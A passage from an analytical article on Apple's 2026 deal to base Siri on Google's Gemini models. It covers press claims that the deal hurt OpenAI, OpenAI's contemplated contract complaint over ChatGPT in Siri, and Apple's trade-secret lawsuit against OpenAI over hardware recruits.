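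The claim soon appeared all over the technology press, including in heise online's *Siri 2.0* and iDrop News' *Why Apple Chose Google's Brain Over OpenAI's Ambition*. These articles all trace back to the same person, so they don't corroborate one another. The Financial Times and Bloomberg figures are consistent, since $1 billion a year comes to several billion over several years, as 9to5Mac's *Apple will pay billions for Gemini; OpenAI decided against Siri deal* noted. Dividing Munster's $5 billion by Bloomberg's $1 billion doesn't establish a five-year contract, because Munster's figure was an outside estimate and neither company has said how long "multi-year" is.

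It is a little puzzling that Apple signed a cloud contract, since companies generally do so to use someone else's computers and Bloomberg had said that Google's model would run on Apple's. The most likely explanation is that Apple expected to need Google's machines before long. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, which draws on reports by Bloomberg and others, says that Apple planned to use two models. The 1.2-trillion-parameter model would run on Apple's servers and power the Siri update planned for the spring. A more capable model would follow with iOS 27 and might run on Google's servers. Apple did move part of Private Cloud Compute into Google's data centres in 2026, which supports this part of the reporting.

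A cloud contract also suited Apple's approach to AI spending. Its competitors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres and model training, and the deal let Apple avoid most of that spending, as iClarified's *Apple Avoids AI Infrastructure Arms Race With Multi-Billion Dollar Google Deal* (2026) reports. If Apple's own models caught up, it could stop renting without being left with data centres it had built itself.

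Kahn and Nolan wrote in Fortune that the partnership was not exclusive, but gave no source. They were at least right in practice, since Apple kept ChatGPT in Siri. It's less clear whether the deal let Apple build Siri on a second company's model alongside Google's, and nobody has reported a clause that allows or forbids it.

| Term | What Apple and Google stated | What the press reported from unnamed or unstated sources |
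|---|---|---|
| Length | "Multi-year" | No number of years |
| Price | Nothing; Cook declined to give details | About $1 billion a year (Bloomberg); several billion dollars over time (Financial Times) |
| Form | A "collaboration" | A cloud computing contract (Financial Times) |
| What Google supplies | Gemini models and cloud technology as the basis for Apple's next models | A custom model of 1.2 trillion parameters, with a stronger one to follow |
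| Where the models run | Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute | Apple's servers first, later perhaps Google's |
| Exclusivity | Nothing | Not exclusive (Kahn and Nolan) |
| ChatGPT | Nothing jointly; Apple alone said the integration would stay | The agreement with OpenAI continues |

### Did Apple reject OpenAI, or did OpenAI decline?

Apple and a person close to OpenAI have given different accounts of why OpenAI didn't get the role. Apple said it had evaluated the available technology and found Google's the most capable. The person close to OpenAI told the Financial Times that in the autumn of 2025 the company had made "a conscious decision to not become the custom model provider for Apple" and had preferred to concentrate on its own device.

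Apple's account is on the record, in a statement that both companies approved and that Cook repeated to investors. But Apple had good reason to say it chose Gemini for its quality, because customers who had waited since 2024 for a better Siri would not have liked to hear that it had picked the cheaper model. Google also had good reason to agree to the wording, which amounted to an endorsement from a demanding customer.

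The leaks are also hard to reconcile with Apple's explanation that Google offered the "most capable foundation". If Gurman is right, Claude did better than Gemini in Apple's tests and Google won on price. Apple could have meant the best foundation available at a sensible price, or the best one for a company that needed cloud computing as well as a model. Google also released a stronger model, Gemini 3, later in November, so Apple may have ranked Google first by January.

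None of this is strong evidence about OpenAI in particular. Apple named no other candidate, and the only leaked ranking puts Claude ahead of both ChatGPT and Gemini. The claim that Apple judged Gemini better than OpenAI's model is a reasonable inference from the words "most capable", but no test results support it.

The evidence that OpenAI declined is weaker still. It comes from one anonymous person, who spoke after Google's win was public. Any company in that position would rather have people think it had walked away. OpenAI declined to comment. 9to5Mac noted that the quotation doesn't establish that Apple made an offer. OpenAI could have decided to say no if asked, and Apple might never have asked.

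Still, the story is believable. Supplying Siri's underlying model would have meant building a custom system for Apple's servers and getting no users, data or visible credit. OpenAI was already disappointed with its existing Apple arrangement and was planning hardware to compete with the iPhone. Kahn and Nolan report that in December 2025 Sam Altman told reporters he saw Apple as OpenAI's main long-term rival, so OpenAI didn't invent the rivalry in January to explain away a defeat. But by December Altman could have read in Bloomberg that Apple was about to sign with Google, so the remark is weaker evidence of what he thought in the autumn.

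The person quoted by the Financial Times did not say in which month of the autumn OpenAI made its decision. Apple was still testing OpenAI's models in September, so a decision then would have removed a real contender. By 5 November Apple was finalising terms with Google, and after that OpenAI would have been turning down work that had already gone to Google.

Reuters wrote in January that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had been "jostling with OpenAI" for the deal. That is consistent with OpenAI competing over the summer and losing interest in the autumn, although the phrase suggests that both companies wanted to win.

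Both accounts can therefore be true. OpenAI talked to Apple in the first half of 2025, and Apple tested its model, which didn't come first. In August Apple turned to Google, which was willing to sell cheaply. That autumn OpenAI's leaders concluded that they didn't want to be Apple's unnamed supplier, possibly because they expected Apple to choose Google. In that case OpenAI neither received a formal rejection from Apple nor refused a contract.

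The accounts would conflict only if Apple had first chosen OpenAI and turned to Google after OpenAI refused. The reporting doesn't support that. Apple favoured Anthropic in June and was negotiating with Google by November. Throughout, the reporting describes OpenAI only as one of the companies Apple was considering.

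## Why the press called the deal a setback for OpenAI, January 2026

Apple and Google did not mention OpenAI in their statement, but much of the press did. On 13 January, a day after the announcement, Kahn and Nolan wrote in Fortune that the deal was "good news for Google, so-so news for Apple, and bad news for OpenAI". Almost everyone agreed that it was good for Google. Opinions on OpenAI varied more, and some writers who called it the loser described it as losing things it had never had.

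### What reporters and analysts wrote

The news agencies were fairly restrained. Liedtke, writing for the Associated Press, called Apple's implicit endorsement "a coup for Google" and mentioned ChatGPT only as an option already available on the iPhone. Duffy, in CNN's *Apple teams up with Google Gemini for AI-powered Siri*, called the deal "a major win for Google" but said it wasn't yet clear whether it would affect ChatGPT on the iPhone.

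Kachwala and Soni of Reuters went a little further in *Apple strikes deal to use Google’s Gemini AI technology for revamped Siri*, where they expected the deal to raise questions about OpenAI's partnership with Apple. They quoted Parth Talsania, chief executive of Equisights Research, who said Apple's decision "shifts OpenAI into a more supporting role", with ChatGPT handling complex questions that users chose to send it. He described ChatGPT's role in Siri fairly, but "shifts" implies that the role was once bigger, when it had been a supporting one since ChatGPT arrived in December 2024.

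The quotations from the larger Wall Street firms were about Google and Apple. Kahn and Nolan quote Bank of America's analysts, who said the deal reinforced "Gemini’s position as a leading LLM for mobile devices" (an LLM is a large language model) and should reassure investors about Google's search business. Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities called the deal a "major validation moment for Google" in the Associated Press article, an "incremental positive" for both companies in CNN's, and "a stepping stone" for Apple's AI strategy in Fortune's. Analysts like Ives advise stock investors, and OpenAI wasn't publicly traded, which may be why these quotations didn't mention it.

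Osipov, writing for the financial site Oninvest, collected harsher opinions from the Financial Times and Yahoo Finance. Gil Luria of DA Davidson thought OpenAI had suffered a major loss. Andrew Friedman of Hedgeye Risk Management called the deal a blow to OpenAI and expected it to help Google stay dominant. Gene Munster, the investor who had valued the contract at up to $5 billion, predicted that the ChatGPT feature would languish because he saw little sense in Apple keeping two major language models.

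In his newsletter of 18 January, the independent technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) described the deal as "cashflow for Google, and a vote of confidence, but not exactly distribution", because the assistant would carry Siri's name, not Google's. TidBITS called the ChatGPT connection "bolted-on" and said Apple was sensible to keep it, since people react badly when a chatbot's personality changes. Search Engine Journal distinguished the models underneath Apple Intelligence from the outside chatbot available for certain questions, a distinction much of the coverage missed.

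Fortune had published a milder piece early on the same day as its "bad news" article. *Apple will use Google Gemini to power Siri* (Nusca, 2026) described the deal as "eyebrow-raising" in substance, though not unthinkable, and didn't mention OpenAI in connection with it.

Writers who follow Apple closely mostly discussed Apple's own embarrassment. *Apple Picks Gemini* (Tsai, 2026) collects their first reactions, including Kyle Hughes's complaint that Apple would be paying Google "for the opportunity to compete with them at all". In *And the Winner of Apple's Great AI Bakeoff is... Google*, Siegler thought the news "must be disappointing to OpenAI", but also noted that Apple was keeping ChatGPT and could still mix models from different companies.

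### Reports that Apple had dropped ChatGPT

Some outlets got the basic facts wrong. The Free Press Journal's *Apple-Google AI Dominance*, published in India on 14 January, said that Gemini was "replacing ChatGPT", which would now be "redundant", and called OpenAI the "unequivocal biggest loser". The article acknowledged Apple's statement that its arrangement with OpenAI was not changing, but evidently gave it little weight.

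Six days later, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rejects Apple's Deal To Build Siri* (2026) almost reversed the newspaper's earlier account. It said Apple had been keen to work with OpenAI but was forced to turn to Gemini because OpenAI was not interested. The article cited the Financial Times, but the Financial Times's source had not said that Apple made an offer or that Google was its second choice.

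CRN Asia's *Why did Apple ditch OpenAI for Google* described OpenAI as "losing default integration across more than two billion Apple devices". OpenAI never had default integration, because ChatGPT in Siri was off until the user turned it on. Most of those two billion devices were probably also too old or the wrong type to run it. The claim seems to be based on Talsania's remark to Reuters, since the article quotes an unnamed analyst's phrase "opt-in queries". Talsania had said that ChatGPT would not be the default, which does not imply that it had been.

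The Decoder changed its account of the deal faster than any other outlet. On 14 January, it wrote in its headline that the deal "pushes ChatGPT to the sidelines on iPhone". By the next day, although nothing about ChatGPT on the iPhone had changed, it had replaced that headline with one saying that OpenAI had reportedly walked away from Apple.

Open Magazine's *Apple, Google and OpenAI* called the deal "a setback for OpenAI" but said Apple had not ditched the company. It described OpenAI as moving from "strategic partner to optional add-on", although ChatGPT had been an optional add-on from the start.

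Readers who had seen "ChatGPT is in Siri" in 2024 could easily mistake "Gemini will power Siri" for news of a replacement, because the two statements sound as if they describe the same role.

### Alphabet's shares and Musk's objection

Several writers saw the stock market's reaction as a sign of the deal's importance. Alphabet, Google's parent company, passed $4 trillion in market value for the first time on the day of the announcement. Kahn and Nolan attributed the milestone to the deal, and CRN Asia took it as proof that investors had noticed.

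The movement was small, though. Duffy reported that both companies' shares were up less than 1% at midday, which for Alphabet is less than $40 billion. Liedtke wrote that Alphabet slipped back below $4 trillion later in the session, and that it had gained $1.4 trillion since early September, when a judge declined to break the company up. The rise on the day of the deal was therefore less than 3% of that gain. Investors had known since November that an agreement was close, so the price may already have included some of its value. But Alphabet was already so near $4 trillion that it needed very little good news to reach it, and doing so isn't evidence about OpenAI's position.

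Within hours, Elon Musk replied to Google's announcement on X, calling the deal "an unreasonable concentration of power for Google", which already had the Android phone system and the Chrome browser. Musk had a commercial interest in the matter. Molla, in *Tesla’s Elon Musk says AI deal with Apple gives Google “unreasonable concentration*, pointed out that Musk's company xAI makes the competing model Grok, and that he had already sued Apple for allegedly favouring ChatGPT, Grok's other main rival, in its App Store.

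His objection still deserves an answer, because Google's models would now help run assistants on both of the main phone operating systems. It was also unclear at first whether the deal was legal. Axios' *Apple picks Google to make Siri smarter* (2026) noted that Judge Amit Mehta's ruling in the search case restricted Google's exclusive deals and barred multi-year agreements, including for generative AI products. A source told Axios that the deal wasn't exclusive and didn't involve search or distribution of the Gemini app, the areas the order covered. Siegler suspected that Apple and Google had made the deal non-exclusive mainly to please regulators.

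If that source was right, Google had gained less power over iPhone users than Musk suggested, because Apple still controlled Siri. Musk complained that Google had too much power, but he didn't claim that OpenAI had lost anything.

### Access to iPhone users, and a view of Apple's plans

Most of the writers who saw the deal as a setback for OpenAI were comparing its position with one it might have won, or with a future in which people would use ChatGPT less. OpenAI had lost nothing it already held, since it had the same feature in Siri and the same contract on 13 January as on 11 January.

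Kahn and Nolan argued that OpenAI might find it harder to add users now that it was "deprived of built-in distribution" to Apple's customers, who they said included about 1.5 billion iPhone users. They also reported signs that ChatGPT's growth was slowing, and suggested that people who liked the new Siri might come to see Gemini as the better model.

ChatGPT stayed in Siri and its app stayed in the App Store, so "deprived" overstates what happened to OpenAI. Supplying Siri's underlying model wouldn't have given OpenAI much distribution, because users wouldn't have seen its name. For the same reason, probably few iPhone owners would credit Gemini for a better Siri unless they followed technology news.

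OpenAI had also built its audience of more than 800 million weekly users largely without Apple. According to a source cited by The Decoder, the Apple partnership had brought OpenAI almost no additional traffic. On 18 January, OpenAI's finance chief wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that weekly and daily use were still reaching record highs (Friar, 2026). This is compatible with the reports of slower growth, because use can keep setting records while rising more slowly.

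But ChatGPT's large audience wasn't necessarily loyal. Evans called its usage "a mile wide and an inch deep", because only about 5% of its users paid and 80% sent fewer than three messages a day. Someone who asks a chatbot two questions a day could easily ask Siri instead, once Siri could answer them. On this view, OpenAI had reason to worry that a better Siri would draw away some of its hundreds of millions of casual users.

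The same worry would have arisen if Apple had chosen Claude or got its own models working, because Siri would still have begun answering questions it used to pass to ChatGPT. If Apple had chosen OpenAI, OpenAI would have been helping to build a competitor to its own app. Evans raised the more specific danger that Apple might send the remaining general-knowledge questions to Gemini instead of ChatGPT. Nobody outside the two companies could rule that out in January, because Apple hadn't shown the new Siri.

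Kahn and Nolan also thought OpenAI would lose insight into Apple's plans. They wrote that as long as Apple depended on ChatGPT "to power Siri", OpenAI had a good idea of what its own planned device would compete with.

The weakest of the arguments is that OpenAI lost insight into Apple's plans, since ChatGPT did not power Siri. OpenAI saw the questions that Siri passed on, and it continued to receive them after January. It could have learned something from them about what Siri couldn't do, but little about the models and features Apple was developing. Building Siri's underlying model might have taught OpenAI much more, because Apple would have had to explain what the model was for. But Apple guards its plans closely, and it would have had good reason to limit what it told a company that was preparing to sell a competing device.

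### How large the forgone contract was

The Free Press Journal wrote that losing the deal would deprive OpenAI of "crucial scale and revenue". OpenAI missed out on the new contract, for which Apple would reportedly pay Google about $1 billion a year. No existing revenue was at stake, because Apple paid OpenAI nothing for ChatGPT in Siri, and any income from people who subscribed through Apple's devices could continue.

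OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to leaked accounts described in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business* (Garfinkle, 2026). An extra $1 billion would have been 7.7% of that.

Those accounts came out only in June 2026. In January, people had Friar's figure, which put OpenAI's annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year if it kept earning at its recent rate, so for a fast-growing company it is much higher than what it actually earned over the past twelve months. RTÉ, citing The Information, gave a more exact figure of $21.4 billion for the end of 2025. The Apple contract would have added 4.7% to that figure.

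The contract was small next to OpenAI's growth, though most companies would be glad to have one worth 5% to 8% of their revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $25 billion by the end of February, according to the same report. It had grown by $3.6 billion in two months, more than three times the reported fee.

The contract would not have reduced OpenAI's losses much either. According to the leaked accounts detailed in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, OpenAI spent $34 billion and took in about $13 billion, a gap of about $21 billion. Even if the Apple work had cost OpenAI nothing, the contract's $1 billion would have closed about a twentieth of that gap.

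The comparison uses the price Google reportedly agreed to, but OpenAI might have asked for more, as Anthropic reportedly did. If the fee covers Google's data centres, OpenAI would have paid part of it to whichever company it rented computers from. If Apple ran the model on its own servers, OpenAI could have kept more of the money, after paying for the custom work.

Siegler thought $1 billion seemed low. But Google could deduct it from its search payments to Apple, an option OpenAI didn't have.

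The sum also leaves out what the supplier had to give Apple. The Information later reported that the agreement gave Apple "a lot more freedom with Google’s tech" than had first been known, and Apple went on to use Gemini's outputs to train its own models. If OpenAI had accepted similar terms, it would have helped Apple build models to replace OpenAI's.

The largest omission is probably the effect on OpenAI's other income. At $240 a year each, before Apple's cut, about 4.2 million ChatGPT subscribers would bring in $1 billion. If Evans was right that 5% of 800 million users paid, OpenAI had about 40 million paying customers, and losing roughly one in ten of them to a better Siri would have hurt it as much as the missing contract. OpenAI also announced in January that it would show advertisements to users on its free and cheapest plans, so it could now lose money when casual users went elsewhere.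 There was no evidence yet that either group was leaving.

### A lost mark of quality

After testing models from several companies, Apple said publicly that Google's technology was the "most capable foundation" for its own. Kahn and Nolan thought this strengthened the impression that Google had overtaken OpenAI. Open Magazine was harsher, arguing that even with 800 million weekly users, OpenAI wasn't yet seen as the safest long-term choice.

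It is hard to tell from Apple's choice how it judged OpenAI's models. Price apparently mattered, the only leaked ranking put Claude first, and OpenAI may not have wanted the work. TidBITS offered a reason that has little to do with model quality: Google was a profitable company with a long-standing relationship with Apple, while OpenAI and Anthropic were still burning through investors' money. A buyer planning several years ahead might well prefer the supplier most likely to stay solvent.

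Some outlets attributed the decision to OpenAI's recent troubles. The Free Press Journal wrote that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had struck users as cold and struggled with basic questions, and that Apple found these faults unacceptable, but it gave no source for Apple's opinion. It also cited the "code red" memo in which Sam Altman told staff in December to improve ChatGPT urgently, and CRN Asia made a similar point.

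The release of Gemini 3 and Altman's memo can't explain why Apple settled on Google, because Apple and Google were already finalising their agreement in early November, before either event. Both may have made Apple more comfortable with its choice before it signed. GPT-5 came out early enough to influence Apple and could have counted against OpenAI, though it doesn't appear in the leaks about Apple's tests.

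OpenAI's reputation could suffer whether or not it had done badly in Apple's tests. Companies choosing an AI supplier would read that Apple had looked at everyone and picked Google, and few would know about the price negotiations with Anthropic. Of the losses writers attributed to OpenAI in January, damage to its reputation has the best support, because it required no change to the iPhone and began as soon as people read the statement. But OpenAI also seems to have had less to lose than the headlines suggested, since Apple had never said that ChatGPT was good enough to run Siri, only that it was the best chatbot to start with.

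### A stronger Google

Friedman argued that even if OpenAI lost nothing itself, it could be worse off because its main competitor had gained. Reuters also presented the deal as strengthening Alphabet in its race with OpenAI. Kahn and Nolan wrote that Google might also get a share of the revenue when people found and bought products through Siri, and might one day persuade Apple to preinstall the Gemini app.

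According to the Axios source, the agreement did not cover distribution of the Gemini app. A preinstalled Gemini app would have been a serious problem for OpenAI, since it would have put ChatGPT's direct competitor on every new iPhone. Apple's payments were too small to change what Google could spend on AI, and Apple's privacy terms kept Siri users' data from Google.

Google was becoming a stronger competitor even without the Apple deal. Evans observed that it had spent six months promoting Gemini through its existing products. In the same week as the Apple announcement, Google launched Personal Intelligence, which let Gemini draw on a user's Gmail, photos, YouTube and search history. ChatGPT users could connect their email too, but they had to set that up, while Google already had the information. This threatened OpenAI more directly than the Siri contract did, because people using Personal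 Intelligence were using Google's own assistant.

Evans saw the Apple deal as part of the same trend. Apple and Google were both treating language models as components for improving existing products, and OpenAI had no phone, email service or photo library to improve. If he was right, OpenAI would have had this problem whichever supplier Apple chose. Winning the contract might have made the problem somewhat worse, by helping Apple improve a product that kept people away from ChatGPT.

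### What later evidence could settle

The claim about access was the easiest to test. Apple counts the requests that Siri sends to ChatGPT, so comparing the months before and after the new Siri's release would show whether OpenAI had lost traffic. The finished software would also show whether Siri still offered ChatGPT without being asked, and whether Apple had given Gemini the same role. Whether Apple kept improving the ChatGPT feature would test Munster's prediction that it would languish.

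The number of people who subscribed to ChatGPT through Apple's devices would be useful evidence of the deal's effect on OpenAI's revenue, but neither company had published it. OpenAI's total revenue would be a poor substitute because it was growing so quickly that even a large loss of iPhone customers might not show.

Growth in Gemini's user numbers could show that Google was gaining on OpenAI, but not that the Apple deal was responsible, since Google was also promoting Gemini elsewhere at the same time. Apple preinstalling the Gemini app would be a clearer sign of the deal's effect. The effect on OpenAI's reputation would be even harder to measure, unless other phone makers or large customers said that Apple's decision had influenced theirs. What OpenAI had learned about Apple's plans would probably become public only if the two companies went to court.

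Some evidence on the first two claims came in May, when Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had not received the benefits it expected from its deal with Apple. AppleInsider added that OpenAI's internal studies had found that users overwhelmingly preferred the ChatGPT app to the version built into Apple's software. OpenAI may have overstated its disappointment ahead of a possible legal dispute, but if it had gained so little from being in Siri, it couldn't have lost much when Apple brought in Google.

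## OpenAI's contract complaint and Apple's trade-secret suit, May to July 2026

On 14 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's lawyers and an outside law firm were considering legal action against Apple over the 2024 agreement that put ChatGPT in Siri. One option was to send Apple a formal notice alleging breach of contract, without suing straight away. Eight weeks later Apple sued OpenAI, accusing it of stealing hardware trade secrets. The suit did not concern Siri.

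### What OpenAI said Apple had done wrong

Much of the complaint comes from one unnamed OpenAI executive's remarks to Bloomberg, which 9to5Mac quotes at length. The executive said that OpenAI had "done everything from a product perspective" and that Apple had not "even made an honest effort". OpenAI had hoped for prominent placement in Siri and billions of dollars a year from new subscribers, but according to Bloomberg, the subscription income "hasn't come close to happening".

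The Next Web reported that users had to say "ChatGPT" to reach the chatbot, and that its answers appeared in small windows with limited information. OpenAI believed this had damaged its brand. The executive also thought Apple had done little to promote the feature.

The first of these points was overstated, since Siri could offer ChatGPT unprompted. Nusca (2026) gave an incidental example in *OpenAI may take legal action against Apple over Siri’s ChatGPT integration*, the day after Bloomberg's report. When he asked Siri whether OpenAI had ever sued Apple, Siri passed the question to ChatGPT, which replied that OpenAI had not. One example doesn't show how often Siri did this, but OpenAI would have trouble arguing in court that it never happened.

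It is harder to judge whether Apple promoted the feature enough. Apple showed ChatGPT at its 2024 conference, let Siri suggest it to people who hadn't set it up, and listed it among Siri's improvements in March 2025. OpenAI evidently expected much more, but Apple only had to provide what it had agreed to.

Neither 9to5Mac nor The Next Web reported any reply from Apple. According to Bloomberg's sources, Apple was concerned about OpenAI's privacy practices, though the reports don't specify which ones. Apple executives had also been "fuming for more than a year" about OpenAI recruiting Apple's hardware engineers, some of whom it offered stock worth millions of dollars more than Apple gave them. The privacy concern may help explain why Apple kept ChatGPT behind permission prompts, but Apple has not publicly defended the design on those grounds.

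### Why OpenAI didn't blame Gemini or Claude

The OpenAI executive told Bloomberg that the possible legal action wasn't a response to Apple's plan to open Siri to other chatbots, because the partnership had never been exclusive. The Next Web pointed out that the new system might even help ChatGPT by listing it in a visible menu.

OpenAI had a good reason to stress that the deal wasn't exclusive. xAI was suing both Apple and OpenAI, partly on the theory that their agreement shut out other chatbots. If an OpenAI executive had complained about losing an exclusive position, it would have helped xAI's case.

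The New York Times, which Nusca quotes, suggested that the threat could be "a bargaining chip" as Apple began working with OpenAI's competitors. Bloomberg's report came out less than four weeks before Apple's June conference, while OpenAI might still have hoped to influence how Apple presented ChatGPT. So the new competition may have affected when OpenAI complained, even if the complaint was about an older issue.

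The executive also said OpenAI hadn't wanted to build the models behind the new Siri because it felt burned by the first deal. "Apple has so much market power that they can dictate terms," the executive said. This new reason is compatible with the one reported in January, that OpenAI preferred to concentrate on its own device, but both come from OpenAI's side.

### What a breach claim would need

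Nobody has reported which state's law governs the 2024 agreement, but both companies are based in California. To win a contract claim under California law, OpenAI would have to show that a valid contract existed, that it met its own obligations, that Apple broke a term, and that the breach harmed it.

The first two look easy to show. Apple (2026) acknowledged in its July suit that the companies had a written agreement governing the ChatGPT integration, and OpenAI supplied the chatbot.

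OpenAI would probably have the most difficulty identifying a contract term that Apple broke. For comparison, Apple's trade-secret suit includes a contract claim against a former Apple engineer. Apple quotes his agreement to "promptly deliver to Apple all documents and materials" when he left, then alleges that he kept a work laptop. OpenAI would need a similarly definite sentence about promotion or placement in Siri. If OpenAI really signed on "a leap of faith", as its executive recalled, it probably left the design to Apple.

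OpenAI might still have an argument without such a sentence. Under California law, every contract includes a duty of good faith, so a company with discretion over how it performs a contract can't use that discretion to deprive its partner of the contract's benefits. The executive's remark about "an honest effort" sounds like this argument. But courts are reluctant to use the duty to add a promise that the parties left out. OpenAI can also hardly claim that the permission prompts surprised it, since Apple demonstrated them six months before launch with Sam Altman in attendance.

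Apple's reported comparison with its Safari search deal would help OpenAI more if it appeared in the contract. If Apple's executives only made the comparison during the talks, it may not help much, because commercial contracts commonly include a clause making the written document the whole agreement.

OpenAI would then have to estimate how many more subscriptions it would have sold with a better design. Its own research found that people overwhelmingly preferred the ChatGPT app. OpenAI could cite this as evidence that Apple had built a poor version, but Apple could reply that people who already had a good free app were never likely to subscribe through Siri.

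The contract is confidential, so this is partly guesswork. OpenAI's lawyers considered a breach notice, but that doesn't prove much, since a notice is easy to send and commits the sender to very little. Bloomberg also reported that OpenAI had made no final decision and still hoped to settle out of court. Bloomberg's sources thought OpenAI was unlikely to act before its trial against Elon Musk ended.

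By early December 2026, no one had reported that OpenAI had sent the notice or sued over the agreement. It could have sent the notice privately, but a lawsuit would almost certainly have become public.

### OpenAI's move into hardware

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it was buying io Products, the device company Jony Ive had started with other Apple veterans, for about $6.5 billion. Apple reportedly pays Google roughly $1 billion a year to supply Siri's underlying model. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed about six and a half years to take in as much from supplying the model itself.

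Tang Tan, another of io's founders, became OpenAI's chief hardware officer. He had spent 24 years at Apple, most recently as vice president of product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch. According to Apple's complaint, OpenAI announced a partnership with Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, and engaged two Apple suppliers, Luxshare and Goertek, for components. OpenAI had working prototypes by November 2025. Apple said that by July 2026 OpenAI employed more than 400 former Apple staff.

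The Next Web described the project in May as an attempt to build an alternative to the iPhone. Bloomberg has reported that the first product will be a doughnut-shaped smart speaker costing more than $300, according to *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026), an article republished by Claims Journal. A speaker would compete with Apple's HomePod, which matters far less to Apple than the iPhone does. But OpenAI told the court in October that it was developing "a new family of devices", so other products will presumably follow the speaker.

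OpenAI can't use the io name on its speaker for now, because in April 2026 a judge barred it from using the name for hardware while a company called iyO pursues a trademark case, MacTech (2026) reported. In March, iyO added a trade-secret claim that names Tan, so Apple was the second company that year to accuse him of taking secrets.

OpenAI bought io about eight months before Apple and Google announced the Gemini deal, so the deal can't have started the hardware rivalry. Apple was still testing OpenAI's models that September, so the purchase didn't immediately rule OpenAI out as a supplier.

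### What Apple alleges

Apple filed its suit on 10 July 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, in San Jose. The defendants are OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, its commercial company OpenAI Group PBC, io Products, Tan, and Chang Liu, an electrical engineer who left Apple for OpenAI in January. Ive is not a defendant, as Fortune (2026) noted.

Apple's main claims fall under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law that protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Apple also accuses Liu and Tan of breaking the confidentiality agreements they signed as employees. It wants damages and a permanent order against using its secrets. No court has ruled on whether any of Apple's allegations are true.

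Apple alleges that Liu kept a work laptop when he left and discovered in February that a flaw in Apple's login system still let him into its network storage. He allegedly told a colleague still at Apple that this was "so funny". Apple says that over the following weeks, while developing hardware for OpenAI, he downloaded dozens of confidential files, including a presentation on how Apple makes and tests circuit boards. Apple says he also helped the colleague prepare for an OpenAI interview and explained how to copy files without alerting the security team.

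The allegations against Tan mostly concern recruitment. Apple alleges that he used its internal code names to ask job candidates about unreleased products, and told them to bring "actual parts" to interviews for "show and tell". One candidate allegedly said he hadn't known people could take such things out of the office. Apple also says that Tan and his colleagues gave new recruits an internal Apple document on security checks for departing staff, before the recruits had told Apple they were leaving.

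Apple also alleges that OpenAI and its associates got one of Apple's partners to carry out a metal-finishing process that Apple considers secret, by making the partner believe that Apple had given permission. This could be more damaging to OpenAI than the laptop story, because OpenAI itself would have used Apple's technique in developing its products, while it could more easily blame the downloads on one engineer.

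Much of Apple's evidence comes from messages left on its own computers, so it is strongest on what departing employees wrote and copied. Apple concedes it has "virtually no visibility" into what happened inside OpenAI. Apple would need OpenAI's records to show that the copied files ended up in OpenAI's designs.

Apple says it wrote to OpenAI about its concerns in February and never got a reply. If so, Apple was investigating three months before OpenAI's contract complaint became public, so the suit was probably not just retaliation.

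### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI responded that it knew of no evidence that the complaint had merit and that it had no interest in other companies' trade secrets, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026). In later filings, it argued that Apple was trying to stop employees from leaving for a competitor and was presenting "ordinary job interviews as acts of trade secret misappropriation".

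Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor quoted in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), said that hiring hundreds of people from Apple is not illegal in California. But he thought OpenAI would have a problem if employees had taken confidential documents and the company was using them.

OpenAI had also just won a similar case in the same federal district. In June, Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit against it a second time, this time without allowing xAI to amend its complaint. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her reasoning that asking a new hire to discuss past work isn't the same as encouraging theft. OpenAI could make the same argument about many of its interview questions, though it would be less convincing if Apple can prove that interviewers asked for unreleased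 parts. The argument also doesn't address the allegations about the downloads and the metal finishing.

### What the judge has ordered

Apple first offered OpenAI a way to avoid an emergency court order. According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI agreed to stop accessing or using Apple's confidential information and to preserve evidence. The two sides couldn't agree on letting Apple inspect devices and accounts, or on a search of OpenAI's systems. On 3 August Apple therefore asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is undecided. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reported that Apple had that month accused at least 11 more former employees of keeping or using its information. OpenAI responded to the injunction request on 31 August.

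On 13 October Judge Edward Davila granted part of a separate request from Apple for early access to evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026), OpenAI had to hand over copies it had already made of employees' devices, the documents it used to interview Apple candidates for its hardware group, and Liu's private messages with his former colleague. Apple could also question Liu, Tan and the colleague under oath.

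Davila refused to give Apple early access to all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries. He postponed several other requests because Apple had described the information it wanted too vaguely. OpenAI had complained that Apple wanted to "rummage" through a competitor's files, an argument Davila called "not entirely frivolous".

Apple's expert concluded that Liu had used one of the company's secret files in March 2026, while he was at OpenAI. The defendants' expert reported no evidence that Liu had used such a file with any AI platform. That finding is narrower, because an engineer can use a file without giving it to an AI platform. Davila declined to weigh the experts' competing findings on whether anyone had deleted evidence.

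At a hearing on the injunction the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant one, but he called Apple's plan to inspect every device holding its secrets a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer, John Desmarais, said the company would limit itself to a few employees. He told the judge that OpenAI had only "a few bad apples", not 400.

The two sides signed an agreement on 15 October, and Davila approved it the following day. The defendants promised not to access, use or disclose Apple's confidential information, to preserve evidence, and to give Apple's expert, within 14 days, copies of the devices and accounts that held Apple's information. OpenAI would copy the devices of 14 employees, according to *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (Levytam, 2026). With the agreement in place, Davila declared the injunction request moot.

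Apple got most of what it asked for in August, including inspections that OpenAI had resisted. But the agreement isn't an admission, and OpenAI avoided an injunction that could have suggested the judge expected Apple to win. Reports on the day of the hearing that the judge would probably side with Apple were out of date within two days.

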